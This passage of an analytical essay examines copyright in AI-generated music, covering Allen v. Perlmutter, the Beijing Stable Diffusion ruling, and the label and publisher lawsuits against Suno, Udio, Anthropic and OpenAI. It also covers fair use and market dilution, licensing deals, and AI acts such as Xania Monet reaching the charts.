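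The Office left several ways for a person to own part of an AI work. If she supplies something of her own, such as a lyric, a drawing or a sung melody, and people can still perceive it in the output, she keeps her rights in it. According to *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (Sookman, 2025), the output may be protected only to the extent that it still reflects what she put in.

A person can also own the copyright in a creative selection or arrangement of AI material. Kristina Kashtanova wrote a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, and made its pictures with the image generator Midjourney. The US Copyright Office registered the text and the arrangement of text and pictures, but not the pictures themselves. A musical equivalent might be a track assembled from pieces of several AI-generated takes. Copying the whole arrangement might infringe the copyright, but copying one of the pieces would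 not.

Editing AI output can also count as authorship. In January 2025 the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image whose maker had repeatedly marked small areas and had software regenerate them. The registration covers the selection and arrangement of the generated parts. Regenerating one passage of a song is similar, so a creator who did it many times with a plan would have a better claim than one who only asked for new takes. By January 2026 the Office had registered thousands of works made with AI.

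### Allen v. Perlmutter: 624 prompts

Jason Allen is challenging the U.S. Copyright Office's view of prompts in a federal court in Colorado. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, made with Midjourney, won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how he worked. He entered prompts at least 624 times and received four images each time. He chose one, had Midjourney make variations of it, and picked the variation he liked. Then he retouched the picture in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

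Allen would not show the Office his prompts, and compared that to explaining a magic trick. He described them in general terms, as instructions about subject, tone, colour, composition and style. The Office offered to consider registering what he had added in Photoshop if he disclaimed the Midjourney image underneath. He refused because he wanted copyright in the whole picture, and sued in September 2024.

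Allen asked the judge to decide the case without a trial in August 2025, and the Office did the same in January 2026. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a running list of its reports on the case, lists no ruling and has no entries after January 2026.

Even a clear win for the Office may leave much of AI music undecided. In a footnote, the Office says the case does not concern models released from early 2025 that let users edit an image step by step in plain English. Allen could only accept a whole image or try again, and the Office found no sign that his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th. A songwriter who keeps a Suno v6 song but gives its chorus to a choir and changes one word of the lyric has a kind of control Allen lacked. The Office could still argue that "give it to a choir" is an idea, since the system chooses what each voice sings.

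### Do hours of prompting make an author?

The Supreme Court rejected labour as a ground for copyright in *Feist v. Rural* (1991). Feist, a publisher, had copied listings from the customer directory that a Kansas telephone company had compiled. Some lower courts had protected such compilations as a reward for "sweat of the brow". The Supreme Court held that a work needs at least a little creativity, and that an alphabetical list of names, towns and telephone numbers has none.

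Hours of prompting therefore don't earn copyright by themselves. Linklaters' *Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials and US Copyright Law* notes that the Office reached the same conclusion about repeatedly revising prompts. In Allen's case the Office went further and treated his 624 attempts as a sign that he lacked control, because he had to keep trying until something acceptable appeared. That inference seems too quick, since photographers take hundreds of frames and novelists discard drafts, and both are still considered authors. The number of attempts alone doesn't show whether a person was steering towards a particular result or just waiting for one she liked.

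Feist also helps Allen, because it set the required level of creativity very low. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports Allen's side as arguing that only an extreme case falls below that level. The Office replies that most of the creative expression came from Midjourney, and that it never called the picture uncreative.

Allen's better precedent is *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884). A lithographic company had sold copies of Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde, arguing that a photograph was the product of a machine and had no author. The Supreme Court held that Sarony was the author, even though a camera made the image, because he had posed Wilde, selected the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and brought out the expression he wanted.

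People who prompt have a strong argument for authorship. Courts now protect almost any photograph. *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1921 that even a simple photograph shows "the personal influence of the author". A tourist who presses a button once can own the copyright in the picture, even if she didn't notice half of what is in it. A creator who specifies a song's genre, pace, instruments and voice, rejects eighty takes and keeps the one whose melody suits the words has made more choices than the tourist. Chance need not defeat the claim either, since an appeals court suggested in 1951 that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the accident as his own. Giving the creator copyright also takes nothing from another composer, because no one else composed the song.

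The best reply is that Sarony's choices went directly into the picture. He chose a pose, and the photograph shows it. Someone who asks for a sad piano ballad gets a piano and probably some sadness, but the melody and harmony come from the model and its random draws. If she had sent the same request to a human composer and turned down eighty drafts, the composer would be the author and she would be the client. It is hard to see why replacing the composer with software would make her the composer. The engraver in the 1951 case differs from her because he made the slip himself. Supporters of AI art sometimes cite Jackson Pollock, whose dripped paint fell partly by chance, but the Office answers that Pollock chose the colours and layers and placed them with his own movements.

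The tourist's rights are also narrower than they appear. A photographer sued Sony for restaging his picture of a girl riding on her father's shoulders, and lost in 2013. The appeals court held that his copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes or the church behind them, because he had not created any of them. By the same logic, a prompter would own only what she contributed.

The Office has the stronger case when a tune comes from a text prompt alone, even if the creator chose it from several finished takes. Allen conceded that picking one shell on a beach may not make someone its owner. A creator who chooses the notes has a stronger claim. In a 1991 case, a man gave a printer a set of maps and detailed instructions for combining them, and an appeals court held that he could be the author because the printer only carried out the instructions. Someone who writes a complete melody for YuE2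 to render has a similar claim to authorship of the tune.

### A different answer from Beijing

A Chinese court has accepted much of the argument that American officials reject. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a man named Li, who had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman. A blogger had used the picture without permission to illustrate a poem. Li had chosen and ordered more than 150 prompt terms, set the software's parameters, and adjusted both after seeing the first results. The court found that these choices reflected his own aesthetic judgement and that the software was his tool. It ordered the blogger to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

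The Beijing court agreed with the Americans that a machine cannot be an author, and it did not treat Li's hours of work as grounds for copyright. It differed from them in holding that a person who selects and revises instructions is shaping the expression. A songwriter with detailed prompts and a record of her revisions would probably have a better chance of owning her tune in Beijing than in Washington, but she could not count on it, because Chinese trial courts don't bind one another. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because it found too little original contribution from the person who had prompted them.

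### An example: her words, the system's music and voice

Suppose an American songwriter writes all the lyrics of an R&B ballad. She then types a short description of the style into a text-to-song system, listens to twenty takes and releases one unchanged. Telisha Jones says she makes Xania Monet's songs in a similar way.

The songwriter owns the lyrics. Copyright in them arose when she wrote them down, and she keeps it because listeners can still hear her words in the song. If she registers her claim, she has to disclaim the music and the recording. In the Office's view, nobody owns the melody, chords, accompaniment or vocal sound, unless the system has reproduced part of an existing song. The company can promise in its terms of service to make no claim on her songs, but it can't give her copyright in these elements.

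Other people may therefore write new words to her tune or record it as an instrumental. A producer may sample the piano introduction without paying her, but may not sample the sung chorus or upload the whole track, because either would copy her lyrics. A singer who covers the song with its original words needs a licence for them. Her copyright in the words gives her a good deal of practical control over the complete song, while a user who let the system write everything would have none. Copying the music is also risky for anyone who doesn't know how she made it, since she might have written the melody too.

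The same division determines which Grammys she could enter.

| Category | What it rewards | Could she enter? |
|---|---|---|
| Song of the Year | Songwriting | Yes, for her lyrics |
| Best R&B Song | R&B songwriting | Yes, for her lyrics |
| Songwriter of the Year | A year's songwriting, including at least four songs on which the writer is not also credited as artist or producer | Not with this song alone |
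| Record of the Year | Mainly performance, production and engineering | Almost certainly not |
| Best R&B Solo Performance | Performance | No |
| Best New Artist | Mainly the artist's performance | No |

The songwriting awards are open to her because the Recording Academy requires human authorship in "the music and/or lyrics". A lyricist normally shares Song of the Year with a composer, but she could win it alone without having written a note. The Academy could still decide that her contribution was not meaningful enough, though that would be hard to justify since she wrote all the words. Someone who wrote two lines and let the system supply the rest would be a harder case.

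Small changes in her method would alter these answers. If she sang her own melody into the system and the finished song kept it, she would own the tune as well as the words. If she then hired a singer and a band to re-record the song, the new recording could have its own copyright, and the singer could enter the performance categories.

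## June 2024 to December 2026: the lawsuits over training and the licensing deals

A songwriter who uses Suno can own her lyrics without knowing whose records the company used to build the voice that sings them. On 24 June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York for copying recordings to train their systems. Music publishers, a German songwriters' society, individual musicians and the owners of Elvis Presley's music have since brought their own cases. Judges in these cases decide whether a company copied unlawfully and what it owes. Some critics conclude more broadly that songs made with such systems don't deserve to be treated as an art form.

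### What the labels accused Suno and Udio of copying

Labels own recordings, so their suits concern copied recordings, not tunes or lyrics. Their first case against Suno covers 560 recordings. They asked for up to $150,000 for each, the most US law allows for wilful infringement. Neither Suno nor Udio had published its training data, so the labels had to infer the copying from what the systems produced.

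The record companies tried to make the systems reproduce famous records. They gave Suno the lyrics of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" and a description of 1950s rock and roll, and got a song whose chorus closely followed Berry's. The complaint shows the two tunes side by side in musical notation. They gave Udio hints at the Temptations' "My Girl", including its year, its co-writer Smokey Robinson and "Hitsville", the nickname of Motown's headquarters, and got a very similar song. They also reported hearing producer tags in Suno's output. These are short spoken or sung signatures that some producers and singers put on their records, such as Jason Derulo singing his own name.

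The matching words in the Berry example prove nothing, because the labels had supplied them. The matching tune is better evidence. The YuE2 tests showed that one prompt can yield very different melodies, so a close match to a particular tune is unlikely to be luck. The tune could still have come from a cover version, however. A producer tag is stronger evidence because it appears only on certain records.

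The labels' case is about the copies of their recordings that Suno and Udio made while developing their models. The labels did not claim that these imitations infringed, since copyright in a recording does not stop anyone from imitating it.

In August 2024 Suno conceded that the tens of millions of recordings it had trained on presumably included some owned by the labels. It compared its model to a child who listens to rock and then writes rock songs. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) summarises a later filing in which Suno also acknowledges taking training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free program that saves streams as files. Suno denies that this was unlawful. It says any copying took place in a back-end process the public never sees, to make a new product, and it accuses the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music.

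In September 2025 the labels added a claim that Suno had downloaded songs from YouTube, a practice often called stream ripping. YouTube lets people play music but does not normally let them download the files, which it protects with a changing code known as the rolling cipher. Section 1201(a) of the US copyright statute forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a work, and the labels say Suno did so. This claim could succeed even if the training was lawful, because courts may not accept fair use as a defense to bypassing such a measure. But the statute does not forbid bypassing a measure that only hinders copying. Anyone can play the songs on YouTube for free, which helps Suno argue that the cipher controls copying and not access. The labels need the court to accept that the cipher controls access to the file behind the stream.

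### The deals with Universal and Warner

Universal settled with Udio on 29 October 2025 for an undisclosed sum and licensed its music for a new subscription service planned for 2026. Udio immediately stopped letting users download their songs, but after complaints it gave them 48 hours to retrieve old ones. On the planned service, people could make and remix songs with music from artists who had agreed to take part, but the results would stay inside Udio, an arrangement the industry calls a walled garden.

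Warner settled with Udio on 19 November and with Suno six days later. Suno's terms were looser than Udio's. Paying users could still download songs, up to a monthly limit, while free users could only play and share them. Warner's artists could choose whether to let people use their names, voices and likenesses in new songs. Suno also promised to replace its existing models with licensed ones. It released v6 the following September, and *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) describes it as the first result of the Warner deal.

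The difference between the two kinds of deal matters a lot to a creator like Telisha Jones. A songwriter with a paid Suno account can still put her song on Spotify, send it to a radio station or enter it for a prize, none of which she could do in a walled garden.

Universal and Sony, which have no deal with Suno, filed a second suit against it on 18 September 2026 over 60,202 more recordings. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) explains that the judge had told them to start a parallel case instead of enlarging the first. Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026) reports the labels' argument that Suno found a roundabout way to train its new model, v6, on unlicensed music. If the labels won the maximum damages for every recording, Suno would owe just over $9 billion. At the ordinary minimum of $750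 a work, it would owe about $45 million.

No court has yet decided whether Suno's training was fair use, though some observers expected a ruling in summer 2026. According to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno wants the second case to wait for the first, and the deadline for motions that could decide the first is 22 June 2027. A ruling is therefore unlikely before the second half of that year.

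Sony is also the only one of the three still suing Udio. After a New York judge refused to let Sony expand its original case, it filed another over thousands more recordings (Law360, *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*).

### Who sued Anthropic and OpenAI

In their report on the Los Angeles ceremony, Richwine and Ross wrote that record labels had sued AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. But the main music cases against Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, came from music publishers, which control compositions, and concern lyrics and sheet music. Labels and publishers are easy to confuse because Universal, Sony and Warner each own both. The best-known music case against OpenAI was brought in Germany by a society of songwriters and publishers.

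| Who sued | Defendant | Over what | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, Sony and Warner labels | Suno | 560 recordings | Warner has settled; no ruling on fair use |
| Universal and Sony labels | Suno | 60,202 further recordings | Suno has asked for a pause |
| Universal, Sony and Warner labels | Udio | Recordings | Universal and Warner have settled; Sony has filed a second suit |
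| Universal, Concord and ABKCO publishers | Anthropic | Lyrics to 499 songs | Both sides have asked for judgment; hearings took place in October |
| The same publishers | Anthropic | More than 20,000 songs | Judge dismissed the claims in November but allowed a new attempt |
| Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell | Anthropic | Lyrics and sheet music | Filed in August 2026 |
| Owners of Elvis Presley's music | Anthropic | 274 songs | Filed in October 2026 |
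| Presley's estate and rights holders | Suno | Copyright, name, voice and likeness | Filed in November 2026 |
| GEMA | OpenAI | Lyrics to nine songs | GEMA won in November 2025 |
| GEMA | Suno | Compositions | GEMA won in summer 2026; Suno considered an appeal |

The case over 499 songs has gone furthest. The publishers say that Anthropic infringed the copyright in their lyrics both by training Claude on them and by letting Claude reproduce them. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) sets out the company's reply that the training was fair use and that users cause any lyrics that appear. In Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*, the judge seems open to the company's defence. At a later hearing, reported in Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, she called its arguments "slippery" and complained that nobody would tell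 her clearly which kinds of output were at issue.

The publishers valued their suit against Anthropic over 20,000 songs at $3 billion. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed the claims, though the publishers may rewrite their complaint. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell allege that Anthropic scraped websites and cut up printed music to scan it, according to Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft*.

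Claude generates text rather than audio, so these cases are only indirectly relevant to AI music. They matter to creators who ask a chatbot for lyrics. They may also produce the first full American ruling on training AI on songs, well before the Suno case does.

Presley's rights holders have sued both kinds of company. They are seeking $150,000 from Anthropic for each of 274 songs, about $41 million in all, according to Kreps (2026), in *Elvis Presley Rightsholders Sue Anthropic for Training on 274 Songs Without Permission*. They say that when someone asked Claude to recreate particular songs for a modern audience, it kept the structure and hooks and lightly reworded the rest, which they consider an unlicensed adaptation.

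The suit against Suno adds a claim over Elvis Presley's likeness. *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026) describes nearly 50 recorded examples that the plaintiffs say infringe their copyrights or Presley's likeness. They rely partly on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects a performer's voice against imitation, including by AI, and so covers imitations that copyright does not. Suno replied that it blocks prompts naming artists or songs and screens the audio and lyrics that users upload.

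Living musicians have made related claims. In a proposed class action, the singer Jason Isbell and others accuse Suno of exploiting the attributes that make them recognisable, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. Eminem has sued the company for copyright infringement, according to *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act* (So, 2026).

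### Two German rulings for songwriters

GEMA collects royalties for songwriters and publishers in Germany. German law has no general fair use defence, so a company that copies a work needs permission or a specific exception. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA against OpenAI over nine German lyrics, including Helene Fischer's hit "Atemlos". ChatGPT had reproduced them almost word for word in response to simple requests. The judges concluded that a model contains a copy of a lyric if someone can recover the lyric from it. They held that the European exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them by computer, did not cover that copy. They also held OpenAI, rather than the user, responsible for the output. Anthropic is asking an American court to take the opposite view on who is responsible.

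GEMA sued Suno, complaining that it produced music confusingly similar to hits such as "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". GEMA won the case in summer 2026, and *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) hailed the result as a landmark. Suno disagreed with the ruling and said it would examine its options, including an appeal (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*).

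Both are serious defeats for the companies, but GEMA built both cases on output that resembled particular songs. It would have a harder time with AI music that resembles no particular song, which is probably most of it.

### The four fair-use factors applied to music

American judges decide fair use case by case, weighing four factors in the copyright statute. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) lists them as the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work.

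Under the first factor, judges ask whether a use is transformative, meaning that it adds something new with a further purpose or different character. The Supreme Court developed the idea in a case about the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". Suno can argue that its software measures patterns across millions of recordings, which is a very different use from playing them to an audience. The labels can argue that people listen to Suno songs for the same reasons they listen to records. A 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of the singer Prince helps the labels. The Court held that new meaning may not be enough when a commercial copy serves substantially the same purpose as the original.

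Whether training is fair use may depend on whether a judge looks at the training alone or at the product as well. In September 2026, the US Department of Justice filed a brief supporting fair use in the American litigation against OpenAI. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, explains that the department's lawyers want courts to separate training from any infringing output. The US Copyright Office, in its May 2025 report on training, considered the product too. It contrasted a model that generates new recordings with one that removes distortion from old ones, and thought the first had a much weaker claim to be transformative because it competes for the same listeners. That is hard to dispute, since developers train text-to-song systems to produce songs.

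The second factor favours the labels because songs are creative works, though judges seldom give it much weight. The third, the amount copied, is less damaging to Suno than its copying of whole recordings suggests. In 2015 an appeals court allowed Google to scan whole books because a search engine needs all the words and shows readers only a few. Suno can argue that a model likewise needs whole songs and that the public hears only new ones, though the near-copies of "Johnny B. Goode" weaken that argument.

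The fourth factor covers several kinds of harm. One is that a near-copy could replace the original, though few people would choose an imitation of "My Girl" when the real one is just as easy to play. A more plausible harm is the loss of the fee that a label could have charged for training. Suno could say in June 2024 that hardly anyone sold such licences, but it has since bought one from Warner. Judges are wary of this argument because it can be circular, since an owner loses a fee only if the law entitled it to charge one. In June 2025, the judges in two cases about books refused to count lost training fees as harm. The growing number of deals gives the labels a better argument than the book authors had, but it can still be circular.

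The only federal appeals court to have ruled on AI training rejected fair use. Ross Intelligence had trained a competing search engine on material derived from the headnotes, or short summaries of points of law, in the legal database Westlaw. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case" and said that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the material for a very similar purpose.

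Both sides of the wider argument consider the ruling important. Madigan (2026) gives the rights holders' reading in the title of *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. In the music cases, it helps the labels that Suno's songs sit beside theirs on the same streaming services and that songs are far more creative than headnotes. It helps Suno that Ross's system did not generate anything and, as Jahner (2026) pointed out before the hearing in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, competed more directly with its source than most chatbots do. The ruling comes from a different region and does not bind the judge in Massachusetts.

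### Market dilution

The labels' most ambitious argument under the fourth factor is market dilution, the idea that a flood of new songs can harm the market for the recordings used in training even if no new song copies an old one.

Streaming illustrates the idea. Suppose a service has a monthly royalty pool of $1 million and 100 million streams, all of songs by human performers, so each stream earns one cent. If 10 million of those streams go to AI songs instead, the owners of the human recordings share $900,000. Their income falls by a tenth even if no AI song copies a melody. Uploads alone do not have this effect, since a song that nobody plays takes nothing from the pool. This example does not show how much income musicians have actually lost.

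The Copyright Office adopted the theory in its May 2025 report, while admitting that it was uncharted territory. It gave the example of thousands of generated romance novels reducing sales of human-written ones, and noted that music royalty pools could suffer in the same way. The report does not bind any court, and the Office did not conclude that training is always unlawful. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* summarises the Office's position as that some uses may qualify as fair and others may not.

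In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about dilution in rulings issued days apart. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use. When authors warned of an explosion of competing works, he answered that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria called that comparison inapt because teaching a child to write does not enable millions of people to produce competing books at almost no cost. He thought dilution would often defeat fair use, and he mentioned songs among the things AI could produce in endless quantities. But he ruled for Meta because the authors in his case had offered no meaningful evidence that dilution was affecting them. His remarks on the theory are not binding, since the result did not depend on them.

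Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) stresses that Judge Alsup's ruling treated training separately from Anthropic's library of pirated books, and refused to excuse the library. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion. A judge who followed Alsup could hold that Suno's training was fair use and still make the company pay for how it obtained the music. Suno would dispute the comparison, because the songs were publicly available on YouTube, whereas Anthropic had downloaded books from pirate sites.

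The theory has since gained powerful critics. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that the Justice Department called it "deeply flawed" because it finds harm in works that infringe nothing. The legal scholar Christopher Yoo makes a more careful objection in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (2026). He would have judges ask which feature of the use caused the loss. The harm counts if a generated song takes listeners from a record because it repeats the record's hook, but not if it takes them because both are gospel songs, since copyright gives nobody a right to a genre or a general style. In Yoo's view, competition that the law permits does not become a legally recognised injury when there is more of it.

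Yoo is right about what copyright owners own. If dilution gave labels a claim against anyone who made too much gospel music, it would protect the genre itself. But "competition is not infringement," which the R Street Institute uses as a subtitle, leaves out part of the problem. Fair use is a defense for someone who has copied, and a human gospel singer doesn't need it because she copied no recordings. Suno did copy them, and the statute requires judges to consider how that copying affects the market. It seems reasonable for them to count the fact that the copies made the flood of AI music possible, although Yoo would answer that this shows only a causal link, not a loss of anything the labels owned.

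Music is probably the best test of the theory. AI songs take the same form as the works used in training, reach people through the same services and earn money from the same pool. The authors in *Kadrey* lost for lack of evidence, but the labels have detailed streaming data they could use. The labels would have to show that listeners switched away from their music, and that songs made by Suno's users, rather than some other source of cheap music, caused the switch. Suno has told the court that the first case may settle whether the theory holds.

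### Does unlicensed training count against the songs?

The labels have sued companies rather than their users, and they have not asked any judge to rule on artistic merit, so none of these cases will decide whether AI music is an art form. People who argue about the category still rely on the lawsuits, and they draw three incompatible conclusions from them.

Some hold that unlicensed training taints the songs. Much of what people admire in a generated song, such as the catch in the voice, the timing of the band and the swell of the choir, derives from performances that musicians gave for other purposes. The usual reply is that a painting made with a stolen brush is still a painting, but a brush contributes nothing that people admire in the picture. Someone who accepts a prize for a generated song accepts praise for qualities that came from musicians who neither agreed to help nor received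 credit. She cannot easily plead ignorance, since Suno has admitted where it got the music. Prize-givers do care whether winners supplied what they are praised for. The Recording Academy took back Milli Vanilli's 1990 Grammy when it emerged that the duo had not sung on their album.

The argument has real force against awards for performance, but it is a much weaker reason to deny that AI music can be art. Milli Vanilli lost their prize because other people had sung the songs, not because the songs were worthless. Singers have always absorbed phrasing from records without naming every source, and we call that influence unless they reproduce a particular passage. Biz Markie's track with the uncleared sample was unlawful, but it was still hip-hop. The argument also doesn't apply to all AI music. ElevenLabs, best known for synthetic speech, launched a song generator in August 2025 with licences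 from Merlin, which represents independent labels, and the publisher Kobalt. A creator who wrote the same lyric and made the same choices there as a Suno user would avoid the taint of unlicensed training, but her artistic contribution would be exactly the same.

American copyright law has a narrow rule about taint. If a work uses someone else's material unlawfully, its author gets no copyright in the part that uses it. The rule could affect a song that reproduces a recognisable tune, but it does not apply to lyrics that a songwriter wrote herself, or to a song in which no one can identify another person's work.

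A second group thinks the companies owe a debt for the copying, but that this has no bearing on whether the music is art. Suno, not its customers, chose the recordings, downloaded them and earned money from the result. Suppose Jones had made one song with v5 and another with v6, with equally good lyrics and equal care. If licensing decided the matter, and v6 were fully licensed, the second song could be art while the first could not, because of a contract between two companies that she had no part in, which is very hard to believe. Similarly, nobody thinks piano rolls became music in 1909, when their makers had to start paying composers.

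This seems the soundest of the three positions on the question of art, but it only removes an objection to Jones's standing. It provides no evidence for that standing and doesn't oblige anyone to give her a prize. Award organisers can exclude songs from unlicensed systems for the sake of the musicians without denying that the songs are well made. People who know about the copying and keep paying for the service may also bear some responsibility as consumers, but that isn't an artistic failing.

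The third position is that licensing will settle the dispute. Music companies fought piano rolls, radio and sampling, and ended up licensing all three. Universal agreed to license its music to Udio 16 months after suing it, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno within a week. A licence can let musicians choose whether to take part and can bring them continuing payments, while a court judgment usually offers only a single award of damages. If every major system trained on licensed music, the charge of theft would apply only to older AI songs, and people could argue about AI music on its merits.

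Licensing has not settled much so far. Universal and Sony sued over v6 in the same month that Suno presented it as the licensed model. The money also may not reach the people who played on the records. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they breached their union contract by licensing recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians, as Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing* reports. Gregory Coleman's drum break earned him nothing for similar reasons. Licensing does not stop dilution, since songs from licensed models compete for the same royalty pool. And if courts find training fair, developers will have much less reason to pay. The Justice Department would welcome that, as its lawyers argued that a duty to buy licences would put American companies at a disadvantage, according to *U.S. Department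 of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026).

The licences could also make AI music a separate category in a way that nobody in Los Angeles was asking for. No statute puts generated songs in a separate legal class, but a contract can treat them differently, and Universal's deal with Udio does so by keeping them inside one service. If other labels insisted on the same terms, AI songs would have their own platform and audience, cut off from radio, record shops and the main charts. A creator who wants recognition alongside other musicians would then have more to fear from being confined to such a platform than from the claim that her song is tainted.

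## 2025 to spring 2026: AI acts reach the charts, and what listeners can hear

Suno lets paying users release their songs outside its platform, which allowed several of them to compete with human performers on the ordinary charts in autumn 2025. But a genre needs a shared sound and an audience that seeks it out, and a chart position is poor evidence that AI music has either.

### How Telisha Jones made Xania Monet

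Jones, a 31-year-old poet and designer from Mississippi, began releasing songs as Xania Monet in summer 2025. She writes the lyrics herself, often from her poems, which she has written since she was 24. Suno generates the music and the voice. Her prompts include "soulful vocals", "slow tempo" and "light guitar", according to AfroTech. She based "How Was I Supposed to Know?", Monet's best-known song, on the death of her father when she was eight. Monet released a 24-song album in August and seven more songs in September, as Lisa Respers France reports in *Xania Monet is the first AI-powered artist…*.

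In September, "How Was I Supposed to Know?" reached number 1 on Billboard's R&B Digital Song Sales chart and number 20 on Hot R&B Songs. Another song, "Let Go, Let God", reached number 3 on Hot Gospel Songs. On the chart dated 1 November, "How Was I Supposed to Know?" entered Adult R&B Airplay at number 30, which made Monet the first known AI act on a Billboard radio chart. Barrett Media (2025) counted about 25 stations playing her and 44.4 million streams, but wrongly reported that she had entered the Hot 100, Billboard's main song chart.

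Hallwood Media, a music company led by the former Interscope executive Neil Jacobson, signed the project that September. The Decoder's *AI artist Xania Monet signs $3 million record deal with Hallwood Media* puts the deal at $3 million. Face2Face Africa, which also cites Billboard, reports that bids reached $3 million before Hallwood closed a "multimillion-dollar" deal. The $3 million is therefore more safely read as the top bid than as the sum Jones received. According to The Decoder, subsidiaries of the major labels stayed out of the bidding because of the lawsuits against Suno. MusicRadar's *Even Better Than The Real Thing?* notes that it was Jones who signed the contract.

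The R&B singer Kehlani objected that someone had won such a contract while "doing none of the work". Kehlani is wrong about the words. Jones told CBS News, in *Creator of AI artist says there's "a real person behind Xania" amid controversy*, that she had put real emotion into them. The objection is stronger when applied to the singing, because an R&B singer's career normally depends on her voice and Jones does not supply Monet's. Monet's manager, Romel Murphy, replied that AI does not replace artists, and that young people love Michael Jackson and Prince without having seen them perform. But Jackson and Prince sang on their own records, so the comparison doesn't address the objection about singing.

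It soon became harder for Monet to get radio play. Some of the stations that had played her belonged to iHeartMedia, a large American radio company. On 24 November the company began telling listeners every hour that its stations were "Guaranteed Human". Venta (2025), in *iHeart Launches Anti-AI “Guaranteed Human” Campaign*, reprints the memo to staff, which rules out AI music with "synthetic vocalists pretending to be human". The memo still encourages staff to use AI for scheduling, show preparation and editing.

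Read literally, the memo would permit AI-generated backing music for a human singer, although Venta's sources described a ban on all AI-generated content, including music. It is also unclear whether an act whose publicity mentions AI counts as pretending to be human. Monet's Apple Music profile calls her "an AI figure", but iHeart promises "real voices" and would presumably refuse to play her anyway. Its rule concerns the kind of performer rather than the genre, so it treats a country song and a gospel song the same way if software generated both voices.

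### Four other AI acts

Other AI acts soon joined Monet on the charts. France cites Billboard's count of at least six AI or AI-assisted acts on its charts within a few months. The magazine thought the count might be too low because AI had become so hard to identify. Monet and four of the best-known acts differ a good deal in who wrote their songs and what the public could learn about them.

| Act | Who wrote the words | Who or what made the music and voice | What the public could learn |
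|---|---|---|---|
| Xania Monet (R&B, gospel) | Telisha Jones | Suno | Jones gave interviews, and the Apple Music profile mentions AI |
| Breaking Rust (country) | Generative software | Generative software, prompted by Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor | The act has a cowboy persona, and some fans learned of the AI from the press |
| Solomon Ray (gospel, soul) | Christopher "Topher" Townsend, with ChatGPT | Suno; Townsend mixed the result | Townsend discussed the AI in interviews, but streaming services carried no notice |
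| Sienna Rose (R&B) | Unknown | Almost certainly generative software | Her Spotify profile described an anonymous neo-soul singer |
| IngaRose (R&B, soul) | A person, according to the act's Instagram profile | Suno | The profile mentions Suno |

Townsend, a rapper, appears to have contributed more to the sound than Jones did, since he mixed and mastered "Find Your Rest" himself with an online service. Unlike Jones, though, he had help with the words. The Christian pop singer Forrest Frank said the songs were not art because AI has no Holy Spirit. Townsend answered that the song was an extension of his own creativity and that a Christian had inspired it, even if no Christian performed it. A musician who already recorded as Solomon Ray complained that nobody was making real creative choices. That seems unfair to Townsend, though it may be true of some AI acts.

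A profile that mentions AI can also mislead listeners. IngaRose's profile says that Suno "refined" the stems and arrangement, which implies that musicians recorded them first. Reporters found no singer behind the voice. They attributed the act to Dallas Little, a producer in South Carolina, because its methods and releases resembled those of his other projects.

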